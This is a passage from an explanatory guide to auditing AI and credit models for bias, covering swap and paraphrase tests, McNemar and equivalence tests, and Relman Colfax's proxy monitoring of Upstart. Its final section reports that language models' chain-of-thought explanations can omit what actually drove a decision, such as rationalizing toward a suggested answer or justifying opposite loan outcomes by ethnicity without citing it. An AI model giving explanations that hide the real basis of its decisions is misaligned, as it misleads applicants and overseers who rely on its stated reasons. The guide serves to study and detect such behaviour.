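The baseline must also come from the model the employer plans to use. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) made small changes to punctuation and synonyms and set a single baseline of 5% for 11 language models. Yet three of those models changed at most 1.3% of their decisions after any kind of swap. A 4% flip rate would be unusually high for one of those three but would fall below the shared baseline.

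An ordinary credit model that always gives the same output for the same fields needs neither control, because if changing only the postcode flips its decision, the postcode change caused the flip.

### A consistent tilt among a few flips

In the review example, the excess flip rate (the swap's flip rate minus the paraphrase's) is 6.2% − 5.5% = 0.7 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is up to 1.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

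McNemar's test checks the direction instead. It ignores the 938 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If the pronoun made no difference to the chance of promotion, each of the 62 flips would be equally likely to go either way, as with a coin toss. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (44 − 18)² / 62 = 10.9

A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tries (p ≈ 0.001). For the paraphrases, the same calculation gives (29 − 26)² / 55 = 0.16, with p about 0.69, so rewording doesn't shift the decisions in either direction.

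An employer would have missed the bias against "she" by checking only whether the swap caused more flips than a paraphrase. Checking only the direction of the flips would have revealed the bias, but not that 5.5% of the recommendations depend on harmless wording.

When there are few flips, the choice between versions of McNemar's test can affect the result. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a study of 21 children in which a lung problem appeared in seven after treatment and disappeared in one. The ordinary version of the test gives p = 0.034 and the "exact" version gives 0.070. The paper advises against the exact version because it too often misses real effects, and recommends a variant called mid-p, which gives 0.039. The ordinary version is also acceptable to anyone who can tolerate slightly too many false alarms.

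Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically why counting flips hides a tilt. Suppose the model would promote one employee 60% of the time as "he" and 50% of the time as "she". If it reads the "he" version twice, its two answers differ 48% of the time. For the "she" version they differ 50% of the time. Their formula for the expected flip rate between the two versions is:

expected flip rate = average disagreement on repeats + (difference in probability)²

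= 49% + (0.10)² = 50%

A ten-point disadvantage therefore adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, and measuring the disagreement on only one version can hide even that. The "she" version alone has 50% disagreement, so the flip rate would show no excess. If "she" lowered every employee's chance of promotion by 2.6 points, the flip rate would rise by 0.07 of a point.

Yang and colleagues found a real case of this in short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, for each person's profession after swapping the gendered words. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, a difference most people would ignore. But changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the chance of seeing such a consistent shift by accident was negligible.

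If the model gave "professor" and "nurse" equal probability for a biography, a change of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few answers changed because the model gave one occupation a very high probability for nearly all of these biographies. The same change could do much more harm in promotion decisions, where many candidates are close to the cutoff.

### What the DiscrimEval results can support

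The difference between size and direction also matters for DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. Tamkin and colleagues varied the stated age, race and gender to make 9,450 questions for Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The model treated women, non-binary people and non-White people more favourably than a 60-year-old White man, and people over 60 less favourably. When the researchers rewrote the questions in several styles, the direction of these effects stayed the same but their size varied.

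Yang and colleagues ran 14 comparisons from DiscrimEval on two Llama models and found similar patterns. With the larger model, changing the person's race from White to Black raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 comparisons produced a significantly larger change than a matched paraphrase did.

These results justify doubt that the models tested respond unusually strongly to race or gender, but they don't show that the models are unbiased. Yang and colleagues tested only whether changing demographics shifted the outputs more than paraphrasing did, not whether the shifts consistently went in one direction, so they could have missed a tilt like the one in the review example. They also point out that they used different models, so their results do not contradict the findings about Claude 2.0.

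### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the smallest net effect that the employer wants to detect and on how often decisions flip. If d is that net effect and f is the flip rate, both written as fractions, a standard formula is:

pairs needed = [1.96 √f + 0.84 √(f − d²)]² / d²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. With a flip rate of 6.2%, detecting a net effect of 2.6 points takes about 720 pairs, and detecting a net effect of one point takes about 4,900. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to do a similar calculation in G*Power, a free program.

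Small tests can look more informative than they are. Basu and Chakraborty say 50 cases give an 80% chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 10% from their 5% baseline, but the binomial test they name gives a chance of about 38%.

These calculations also assume that every pair is independent. If the employer tries ten pairs of names in each of 100 reviews, the 1,000 comparisons are not independent, because one unusual review can affect ten of them. The employer should group the results by review when calculating the uncertainty, which statisticians call clustering the standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for this, cites evidence that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when a test samples the same item repeatedly.

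Reducing noise sometimes takes less work than writing more pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends averaging several answers to each question or using the model's probabilities. It advises against changing the temperature just to make the results steadier. The pain-management audit cited earlier used the same random seed, which controls a model's random choices, for both versions of each case. Averaging measures the effect more precisely, but if the model will give only one answer after launch, the employer still has to report how often a single answer flips.

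### Testing many details at once

Testing more details produces more false alarms. If an employer tests 20 details and none has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 0.05 level. Yang and colleagues' 120 MedPerturb tests would produce about six false alarms on average if no edit had any effect.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The pronoun result in the review example, at about 0.001, would still be significant. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects it flags, which is useful when screening hundreds of combinations for further study.

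Both corrections make real effects harder to detect. A company could hide the effect of a harmful swap by testing it alongside 200 irrelevant ones and correcting for them all. The best protection is to name the few most important tests in advance and correct for those separately. The tester can treat any other apparent effect as a suspicion to check on new reviews.

### Opposite effects that cancel

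A net effect near zero can conceal harm to particular groups of employees. Suppose another model flips 60 decisions out of 1,000, with 30 against "she" and 30 against "he". The net effect is zero, and McNemar's test finds nothing. But the results could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Department | Reviews | Against "she" | Against "he" | Net effect against "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
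| Engineering | 500 | 25 | 5 | 4 points |
| Human resources | 500 | 5 | 25 | −4 points |
| Both | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Within each department, McNemar's test gives 20² / 30 = 13.3 (p < 0.001). The model seems to favour men for engineering and women for human resources. These opposite effects cancel to give an average of zero, but that does not help a woman in engineering.

Averages can also hide large differences in flip rates between types of decisions. Basu and Chakraborty changed the prestige of a source, for example by attributing a study to a community college instead of Harvard. This flipped 5.8% of decisions overall but 22.6% of investment recommendations.

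The employer should choose which departments and groups to compare before testing, and make sure each has enough reviews. Searching dozens of groups afterwards will almost always turn up one that looks badly treated.

Combinations of characteristics also need checking, because a model may treat Black women worse than its separate responses to race and sex would predict. The tester can make four versions of each file, one for each combination of race and sex. Suppose the model approves 70% of the White men, 68% of the White women and 66% of the Black men. If the effects of race and sex added together, it would approve 64% of the Black women. If it approves 58%, the additional six-point drop comes from the combination.

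*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) recommends comparing combinations with this kind of additive prediction. Comparing them only with the overall average can make two separate effects look like an additional effect of the combination. Matching the prediction doesn't establish fairness, though, because at 64% Black women would still be worse off than everyone else.

### Why "not significant" is not "safe"

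Suppose the employer had tested only 100 reviews and found five flips against "she" and two against "he". The net effect would be three points, slightly larger than in the full test, but p would be about 0.26. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but the true net effect could plausibly be as high as eight points. If a company passes a model whenever the difference isn't significant, its testers have a reason to run small tests.

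An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe how it works:

1. Before testing, choose the largest effect that is too small to matter. Suppose the employer allows a net effect of at most one percentage point in either direction.
2. Estimate the effect and its 90% confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.
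3. Conclude that the effect is small enough only if the whole interval lies within the limits.

The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One checks whether the effect is below the upper limit, and the other checks whether it is above the lower limit.

The interval for the net effect comes from its standard error. Using the variance formula in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, with f as the flip rate and d as the net effect:

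standard error = √[(f − d²) / N] = √[(0.062 − 0.026²) / 1,000] = 0.0078

The 90% interval is 2.6 ± 1.645 × 0.78, or about 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. All of it is above the one-point limit, so the model exceeds the employer's tolerance. The model would have passed with an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. An interval from 0.2 to 1.8 would be inconclusive, and the employer should then test more reviews.

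*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this rule for regulators because it makes the company demonstrate that any disparity is within the tolerance. The rule also keeps a model from failing because of a negligible disparity. With millions of records, a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point can be statistically significant, but the model will still pass an equivalence test.

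One objection to equivalence tests is that they fail good models when the sample is small. With 1,000 reviews and a flip rate of 6.2%, the interval extends 1.3 points on either side of the estimate, so a model whose 62 flips split evenly, 31 in each direction, would still fail the one-point limit. A neutral model would need about 5,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing.

That is a reasonable demand on an employer, which can easily generate thousands of swaps. A hospital testing a model for a rare disease may be unable to meet it. If so, the hospital should report that the test was inconclusive instead of widening the limit until the model passes.

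Which error matters more also depends on who is testing. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where the main concern is a false accusation, and screening for early warnings, where the main concern is missing a problem. A regulator that wants to fine a lender needs strong evidence that the model exceeds the limit. An employer deciding whether to launch a model can instead demand evidence that it stays within the limit, since delaying a launch usually does less harm than wrongly denying people promotions.

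### A null result with its limits stated

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show how to report a test that finds no clear bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five current language models, using job applications, loan files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 main comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

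They then planted artificial disparities in the emergency rankings to check what the test could have detected. When they moved one group by 0.50 of a rank position, the test measured a shift of 0.48. It could not clearly detect disparities of 0.05 or 0.10.

They had also set a tolerance of 0.067 positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study. They found no significant bias in hiring, lending, or emergency care, but they could rule out a penalty of that size only for hiring, where they had extra data. The smallest effects they could detect were about 0.13 positions for lending and 0.23 for emergency care, so a penalty above the tolerance could have gone undetected in those two settings.

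Being listed first also raised candidates by 0.11 positions, which is about as large as, or larger than, the effect of any racial group. An employer whose model ranks candidates side by side should shuffle their order, or it may mistake the advantage of being first for an effect of the name.

### When the swap and the paraphrase have equal effects

Suppose a gender swap changes 15% of a model's decisions, a matched paraphrase also changes 15%, and neither shifts the results consistently in one direction. The employer then has no evidence that the model responds to gender in particular, but about one decision in seven depends on wording that should make no difference. This instability is a reason to hold back the launch even if it harms every group equally.

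Even in the original review example, 55 employees in 1,000 would get a different recommendation if their manager had made a harmless change, such as writing "completed" instead of "finished". A recommendation that depends on such a change is hard to justify to the employee.

An unstable model is also harder to test for bias. With a 15% flip rate, testing 1,000 reviews gives a 90% interval of about two points either side of the net effect, so a consistent one-point disadvantage for women would usually go unnoticed. Instability can also affect some groups more than others. If women's reviews more often put them close to the promotion line, harmless differences in wording will decide more of their cases.

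The best defence of an unstable model is that managers are inconsistent too. The employer can test this by giving the original reviews to some managers and the paraphrases to others, then counting how often their recommendations differ. A model that changes 5.5% of its recommendations may be an improvement if managers disagree on 20% of the reviews, but not if they disagree on only 2%.

The written standard should therefore limit the paraphrase flip rate separately from the effect of the swap. Without that limit, a model could pass the pronoun test because paraphrasing changes its answers as often as swapping pronouns does.

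## Testing whether a variable stands in for a protected group

Suppose a lender swaps postcodes on thousands of loan applications and finds a large, consistent effect on the model's output. This doesn't show whether the model has learned something about the district or is using the postcode as a proxy for whether an applicant is Black.

A swap test can't show whether a variable stands in for a protected group, because it covers only the finished model, and very different facts about borrowers can produce the same model. In the invented figures below, the two districts have equal populations. Group A makes up 80% of the northern district, and group B makes up 80% of the southern one.

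| Default rate | Case 1, north | Case 1, south | Case 2, north | Case 2, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 4% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Group B | 8% | 8% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Everyone | 4.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

In case 1, group B defaults more often, perhaps because past discrimination left its members with smaller savings. The district itself has no effect. In case 2, only the district matters. A model whose only input is the postcode learns the same default rates in both cases, 4.8% for northerners and 7.2% for southerners, so it makes the same decisions and gives the same swap results.

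To tell the cases apart, the lender has to ask two further questions:

- Does the variable predict which group a person belongs to?
- Does its value to the model come from that prediction?

The postcode predicts group membership equally well in both cases, so predicting group membership isn't enough to make it a proxy. The cases differ in why the postcode helps predict the outcome. Among group A borrowers alone, it doesn't help at all in case 1, but in case 2 it helps as much as it does among all borrowers.

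US lenders would call the postcode in case 1 a "close proxy". *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) gives local geography as a common example. It is the first of four reports by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax on Upstart, an American company whose model approves and prices personal loans for banks. Few other public documents show how anyone tests a working credit model for proxies.

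### A Howard graduate and an NYU graduate

The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Advocacy Organization Calls on Congress, Regulators to Crack Down on Consumer Lenders* (2020) announced the results of a swap test on Upstart. The center, a nonprofit that campaigns on student debt, entered fictional borrowers into Upstart's online rate-check tool, changing only the college and keeping income, savings, occupation and loan amount the same.

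A graduate of Howard University who refinanced student loans would pay $3,499 more over five years than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University (NYU). A graduate of New Mexico State University would pay at least $1,724 more than the NYU graduate. Howard is a historically Black university where 89% of students are Black, and nearly 59% of New Mexico State's students are Hispanic. Fewer than 20% of NYU's students are Black or Hispanic. The test covered too few colleges to show how minority-serving colleges fare in general, but it was good evidence that the college affected the price.

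Upstart disputed what the price difference meant. In a letter to five Democratic senators, it called the study "inaccurate and misleading", but the senators' review, *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, notes that Upstart did not dispute the higher price for the Howard graduate.

Upstart explained that its model used the average admission-test score of a college's incoming students, not the college's name or its students' race. Upstart argued that this score was only weakly related to race. Black people made up 18% of its applicants from the lowest-scoring colleges and 11% of those from the highest-scoring ones. By comparison, they made up 25% of applicants with the lowest credit scores and 8% of those with the highest. These figures help to show how well the test score predicts race, but not whether the score is useful to the model because it predicts race.

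Upstart also compared predicted defaults with actual ones. At each level of predicted risk, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted at similar or slightly higher rates than others, so the model did not seem to overstate their risk. This is useful evidence, but a pure proxy can produce the same pattern. In case 1 above, the postcode is only a proxy, yet group B's default rate of 8% is higher than the model predicts in either district.

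The senators objected that using average test scores means judging applicants by the other people at their college, much like using school default rates in the Earnest case.

Upstart then removed admission-test scores from the model and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one of these colleges earn $44,000, which is 10% above their group's average, the model treats them as if they earned $55,000, which is 10% above the average for other colleges. Because the adjustment depends on the racial make-up of colleges, a lender should get legal advice on current rules before copying it.

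Upstart accepted Relman Colfax as an independent monitor under an agreement dated 1 December 2020 and published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation. The monitor tested only the changed model and did not measure the effect of the changes. In its final report (2024), Relman Colfax takes no position on the center's study. The monitor's findings therefore neither confirm nor refute the Howard result.

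### Predicting race from the model's inputs

The monitor first needed borrowers' race, which Upstart did not have on record. Upstart supplied estimates based on surname and address, a method the FTC now calls "dodgy". If the estimate gave someone a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White, that person counted as half a borrower in each group. Errors in these estimates tend to make any real link between the inputs and race look weaker than it is.

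Relman Colfax next set a baseline in its second report (November 2021) with a "null model", which used no inputs and assigned race at random in proportion to each group's share of borrowers. If 12% of borrowers were Black, each borrower had a 12% chance of being labeled Black.

The monitor scored the guesses with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of people labelled Black who are Black, and recall is the share of Black people whom the model labels Black. Suppose a sample includes 100 Black borrowers, and a model labels 80 people as Black, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 score is 0.44 out of a possible 1.

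The monitor then used Upstart's inputs to build two surrogate models, which are simpler models that people can inspect in place of a complicated one, to predict race instead of loan default. They were a ridge logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. If the inputs contained strong proxies for race, the surrogates should have done much better than the null model. Relman Colfax repeated the test for sex and for being 62 or older in its third report (2022).

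| F1 score when predicting | Race | Sex | Age 62 or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, no inputs | 0.434 | 0.649 | 0.062 |
| Ridge logistic regression, all inputs | 0.495 | 0.748 | 0.557 |
| Random forest, all inputs | 0.480 | 0.694 | 0.538 |

For race, using all of Upstart's inputs raised the score by at most 0.061. The monitor judged this gain, and the larger one for sex, too small to matter. People can reasonably disagree about how large a gain must be to matter, so a lender that copies the test should write down a limit before running it.

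A weak overall result can still conceal one suspicious input. To find any such input, the monitor calculated each variable's Information Value, which measures how differently two groups are spread across the variable's categories:

Information Value = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Here a and b are the shares of the two groups that fall into each category. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other own their homes, the Information Value of home ownership is:

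(0.6 − 0.4) × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.6) × ln(0.4 / 0.6) = 0.16

The monitor planned to investigate any variable above 0.3, a conventional threshold. In the home-ownership example, a gap of about 64% to 36% would reach that threshold. For race, every variable was below 0.1, which corresponds to a gap of about 58% to 42%.

Near-duplicate variables can make this ranking misleading, because they share the predictive power and none of them stands out. The monitor condensed the overlapping variables into separate components and trained another surrogate on those. It had to remove about 200 components before this surrogate did no better than the null model, because the information about race was spread thinly across many inputs.

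If any variable had exceeded 0.3, the monitor would have retrained Upstart's model on White applicants only and then on non-White applicants only, each time with and without the suspicious variables. This step would separate the two cases in the opening table. Everyone in the White-only data has the same race, so a variable that works only by indicating race can't make the model more accurate there. If removing the variable makes the model less accurate, it must be providing some other information.

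The monitor did not do this retraining for race because no variable reached the threshold. The non-White half of the test would have been harder to interpret, since it combines Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and a variable could improve the model in that half just by telling those groups apart.

### Combinations that escape the tests

Two inputs can identify a borrower's group together even if neither predicts it alone. Suppose half of each group rents and half of each group has a store card. In group A the renters have the cards, and in group B the non-renters do. Neither input alone predicts group membership, so each has an Information Value of zero, but together they identify every borrower's group.

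Upstart's model creates combinations like this during training, and the monitor could not detect them. A logistic regression that adds up the two inputs would also miss the pattern. Retraining within each group wouldn't help, because the monitor would retrain only after a variable looked suspicious on its own.

The random forest can combine inputs, so it would probably have scored well above 0.480 if some combination revealed most borrowers' race. But it may have missed a combination that Upstart's model learned. A combination that reveals the race of only a small group of borrowers would also barely change the overall score.

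The monitor found no evidence of proxies for race but could not rule them out. It suggested that Upstart weigh the risk of undetected proxies against the benefits of a complex model, and consider a model structure that is easier to interpret. Upstart said it already did so.

### Why predicting age did not prove a proxy

Upstart's inputs predicted age far better than race. They raised the F1 score for identifying borrowers aged 62 or older from the null model's 0.062 to 0.557. Random guessing earns an F1 score equal to the group's share of the population, so the null model's score suggests that about 6% of borrowers were in this age group. The increase is unsurprising, because many credit variables measure lengths of time that are limited by a borrower's age, such as how long a credit card has been open.

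Several variables had an Information Value above 0.3 for age, so this time the monitor retrained the model within groups. It trained one version on borrowers under 62 and another on borrowers aged 62 or older, each with and without those variables. Removing the variables changed the accuracy of both versions slightly, and at least one of the changes was statistically significant. The variables therefore contained predictive information beyond whether a borrower was under 62, and the monitor concluded that they were probably not proxies for age.

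That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a close proxy is a variable whose predictive value comes solely *or largely* from the protected characteristic. A small effect within each age group shows that the variable's value doesn't come solely from age, but most of it still could. For example, removing a variable might add ten points of error to the full model but only one point within each age group. A lender should compare the sizes of the two effects as well as checking whether the effect within age groups is significant.

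Age also varies within each group. The under-62 data includes both 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds, so graduation year could improve the model for that group purely as a measure of age. Narrower age bands would make a better test, though each would contain fewer borrowers.

The monitor still recommended caution with graduation year, which is less directly linked to repayment than ordinary credit records are. Lenders often cap a variable to limit how much it can reveal about age. For example, a lender might treat every account older than 120 months as 120 months old. Upstart already capped some variables and, on the monitor's advice, agreed to cap graduation year and similar variables more tightly.

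### Approval rates for Black applicants

None of these tests shows how often each group gets a loan, so the monitor measured that with the approval ratio, which is a group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Lenders call this the adverse impact ratio, or AIR.

The monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative only when a ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. The 0.90 threshold is stricter than the 0.80 used in the four-fifths rule. The monitor chose it because a lender can quickly build other versions of an automated model and measure their effects, whereas an employer can rarely predict what effect a different hiring test would have.

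The threshold also keeps trivial harms from blocking large improvements. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group worse off would exclude this model.

The monitor compared all applicants whom at least one bank would consider, without adjusting for credit scores or other measures of risk. Adjusting for them would assume they are justified, but a different measure might predict repayment equally well and leave a smaller gap between groups. Because the comparison is unadjusted, a ratio below 0.90 does not prove unlawful discrimination.

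In data from the first quarter of 2021, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and people aged 62 or older did better than their comparison groups. The gap for Black applicants remained in early 2022. Upstart called it "an industry-wide challenge" caused by decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

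The monitor found no price gap larger than its limit of 0.30 standard deviations. But prices and approvals depend on each other, because Upstart's system first calculates an interest rate, then denies the loan if the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. The same difference in predicted risk can therefore lead to higher prices at a bank with a high maximum and more denials at a bank with a low one.

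Upstart's earlier evidence could not have revealed the approval gap. The company had told the senators that in 2019 its model approved 46% more Black applicants than a traditional model would have. But the model also approved 46% more White applicants, and when both rates rise by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. For example, if approval rates of 30% for White applicants and 21% for Black applicants rose to about 44% and 31%, the ratio would be 0.70 both before and after. The additional loans may still have helped many Black borrowers.

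### Three tests, three questions

| Test | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| College swap | Does changing the college change the price? | Yes, by $3,499 between Howard and NYU |
| Proxy tests | Do individual inputs matter mainly because they track a protected group? | No evidence of this for race, sex or age |
| Approval ratio | Does the model approve one group less often than another? | Yes, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 |

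These findings would be compatible even if all three tests had examined the same version of Upstart's model. For example, income changes decisions in a swap test and helps to predict repayment within every racial group, so it is not merely a proxy for race. But relying on it still lowers the approval ratio of a group that earns less.

A model may contain a proxy that lowers one group's approval rate while another input raises it by the same amount. The approval ratio would then be close to 1, and only a proxy test would reveal the problem.

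A launch committee that saw only the proxy results might have approved Upstart's model without looking for a better one. Each finding calls for a different response. If a swap has an effect, the lender should check it against the permitted routes in its written standard. If a variable is a proxy, the lender should normally remove it. If the approval ratio is low, removing a single input may not help, so the lender should compare whole models.

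### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

Because of the gap for Black applicants, the monitor trained many versions of Upstart's model with different inputs and settings. It applied the disparate impact rules of the time, which still cover mortgages but are no longer part of Regulation B. It focused on two versions, Model 2 and Model 4. The error points come from Upstart's own measure, which covers both defaults and early repayment.

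| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |

Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error presumably came mostly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as defaulters. The profit estimates are rough because they treat the predictions of Upstart's model as true. The monitor had evidence that this model overestimated defaults, so the model probably rejected some people who would have repaid.

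The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended its method for future updates instead. Upstart accepted nearly everything, including the 0.90 threshold, but by the final report in March 2024 the two sides still could not agree on when an alternative is accurate enough.

Their dispute concerns a routine way of testing models. The lender divides its past loans into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and measures its error on the fifth. It does this five times so that each part serves as the test once. The invented errors below resemble the comparison between Upstart's model and Model 2:

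| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative | 475 | 494 | 505 | 515 | 535 | 504.8 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

The monitor looked at how much the existing model's error varied. In this example, as in the monitor's analysis of Upstart, the average error has a standard error of 10 points, so the average in a similar test would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the true value. The monitor argued that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it launches a model, so an alternative whose average error is within 10 points of the existing model's serves the business about as well. By this standard, Model 2 would pass and Model 4 would fail.

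Upstart compared the two models directly. Some parts of the data contain loans that are harder to predict, which raises both models' error, so the variation between parts is little help in judging which model is better. In the example, the alternative model is worse on every part, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.2 points. Upstart also argued that it depends on accuracy more than a traditional bank does, because outside banks and investors fund its loans and may leave if its predictions get worse.

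The monitor answered that a difference can be consistent and still be too small to matter. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one of them designed to reduce the racial gap. On other loans from the same period, that model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points higher overall and lower on two of five parts of those loans. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the monitor had to use a simplified version of Upstart's model and had used later loans to choose which inputs to remove.

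The monitor's other argument is stronger. A lender builds its original model to maximize its chosen measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. If the lender insists on equal accuracy, it will rarely adopt an alternative, and the search for one risks becoming what the monitor called "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, though the monitor did not verify this.

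Upstart had the better way of measuring the difference, but the monitor was right that some loss of accuracy should be acceptable. The monitor's limit is flawed because it depends on the amount of testing. The limit was 10 points with five parts, but it would have been about 5 points with the 15 parts that Upstart normally used. Model 2 would then have passed by only 0.2 points, although the loss of accuracy from using it would have been exactly the same.

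A lender can avoid this by deciding before the search how much accuracy it is willing to lose, using its ordinary practice as a guide. Upstart usually updates its model only if the new one is at least one point more accurate, because a smaller gain doesn't justify switching. It would struggle to argue that a loss of half a point is unacceptable. The monitor also describes lenders that rebuild a model only when a standard measure of its accuracy falls by more than 5%, and they could apply the same limit to alternatives.

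The lender can then compare the models directly and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference is below its limit, as in an equivalence test. With the invented figures, the lender would accept the alternative if its limit were a loss of six points, but not if it were three.

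## Finding influences that the model does not mention

Every test so far has started with a detail that somebody already suspected. A lender may think to swap postcodes, colleges and names, but not grammar. One language model denied a loan to Li Wei, a fictional applicant, when the application was full of grammatical errors. It approved the same application in flawless English, with the same income, debts and credit score.

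The model's explanations did not reveal this. Its explanation for the denial was that the credit score of 584 was too low. Its explanation for the approval included the same score but put more weight on the applicant's low debts and stable profession. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it sensible.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence that this reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. In one case, the prompt suggested that the answer to a problem was 4, and the model worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation gave 4.

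The Li Wei example comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automatic search for influences that nobody has listed and the model does not mention. The paper calls these "unverbalized biases", using "bias" to mean any consistent shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

### How the search works

Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 résumés and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Each model had to reason step by step and then accept or reject the applicant. For each of the three tasks, the search goes as follows:

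1. Propose concepts. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and lists attributes that might sway a biased person, such as tone or religion. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
2. Write the pairs. For each concept, another model rewrites each application twice, making the attribute clearly present in one version and absent or reversed in the other.
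3. Discard confounded pairs. A third model reads up to 100 pairs per concept and rates from 1 to 5 how well they isolate it. The concept survives only if at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
4. Set aside what the model already discusses. The tested model judges the original applications. If more than 30% of its responses cite the concept as a reason, the concept is not hidden.
5. Test in stages. The tested model judges 200 pairs, then more, with the sample doubling at each stage. McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts.
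6. Check the reasons again. Another model reads the reasons in the pairs whose decision flipped. If more than 30% of them cite the concept, the search drops it.

Testing in stages saves money because the search can stop testing a concept early if the evidence is already very strong, or if the concept has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely, so the search requires much stronger evidence in the early stages.

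Step 3 removed 235 of the 556 concepts that reached it, or 42%. It removed 65% of the hiring concepts but only 20% of the loan concepts, because it is hard to change a résumé without changing the applicant's qualifications. For example, the pairs for college prestige sometimes replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. The search therefore produced no result for college prestige in hiring, so prestige may still affect the model's decisions. To test this, an employer would have to write pairs by hand that list the same degree from two different colleges.

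Some imperfect pairs also get through. In one published example, a man with a good credit score asks to borrow $73,937 for a holiday. The casual version says he wants to "relax and have some great times", while the formal version says he wants to take his family. The model approved only the formal version, but mentioning his family may have helped as much as the tone.

### What it found in loan decisions

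The table gives the main hidden influences on loan approval. Where the search tested two wordings of the same idea, it shows the range.

| Version that got more approvals | Model | Increase in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless English, not frequent errors | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 points |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 points |
| Formal tone, not casual | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
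| | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 points |
| Minority religion, not majority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |
| Minority race or ethnicity, not majority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 to 6.0 points |
| | QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 2.2 points |
| Female applicant, not male | Five of the seven models | 1.5 to 2.8 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses to pairs where its decision flipped. In a test of ethnicity, it used the same income to justify opposite decisions. The applicant was a janitor who reported earning $156,564 a year. The model denied the loan for possible fraud when the applicant was Caucasian, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor, but approved it when the applicant was African American, calling the income strong.

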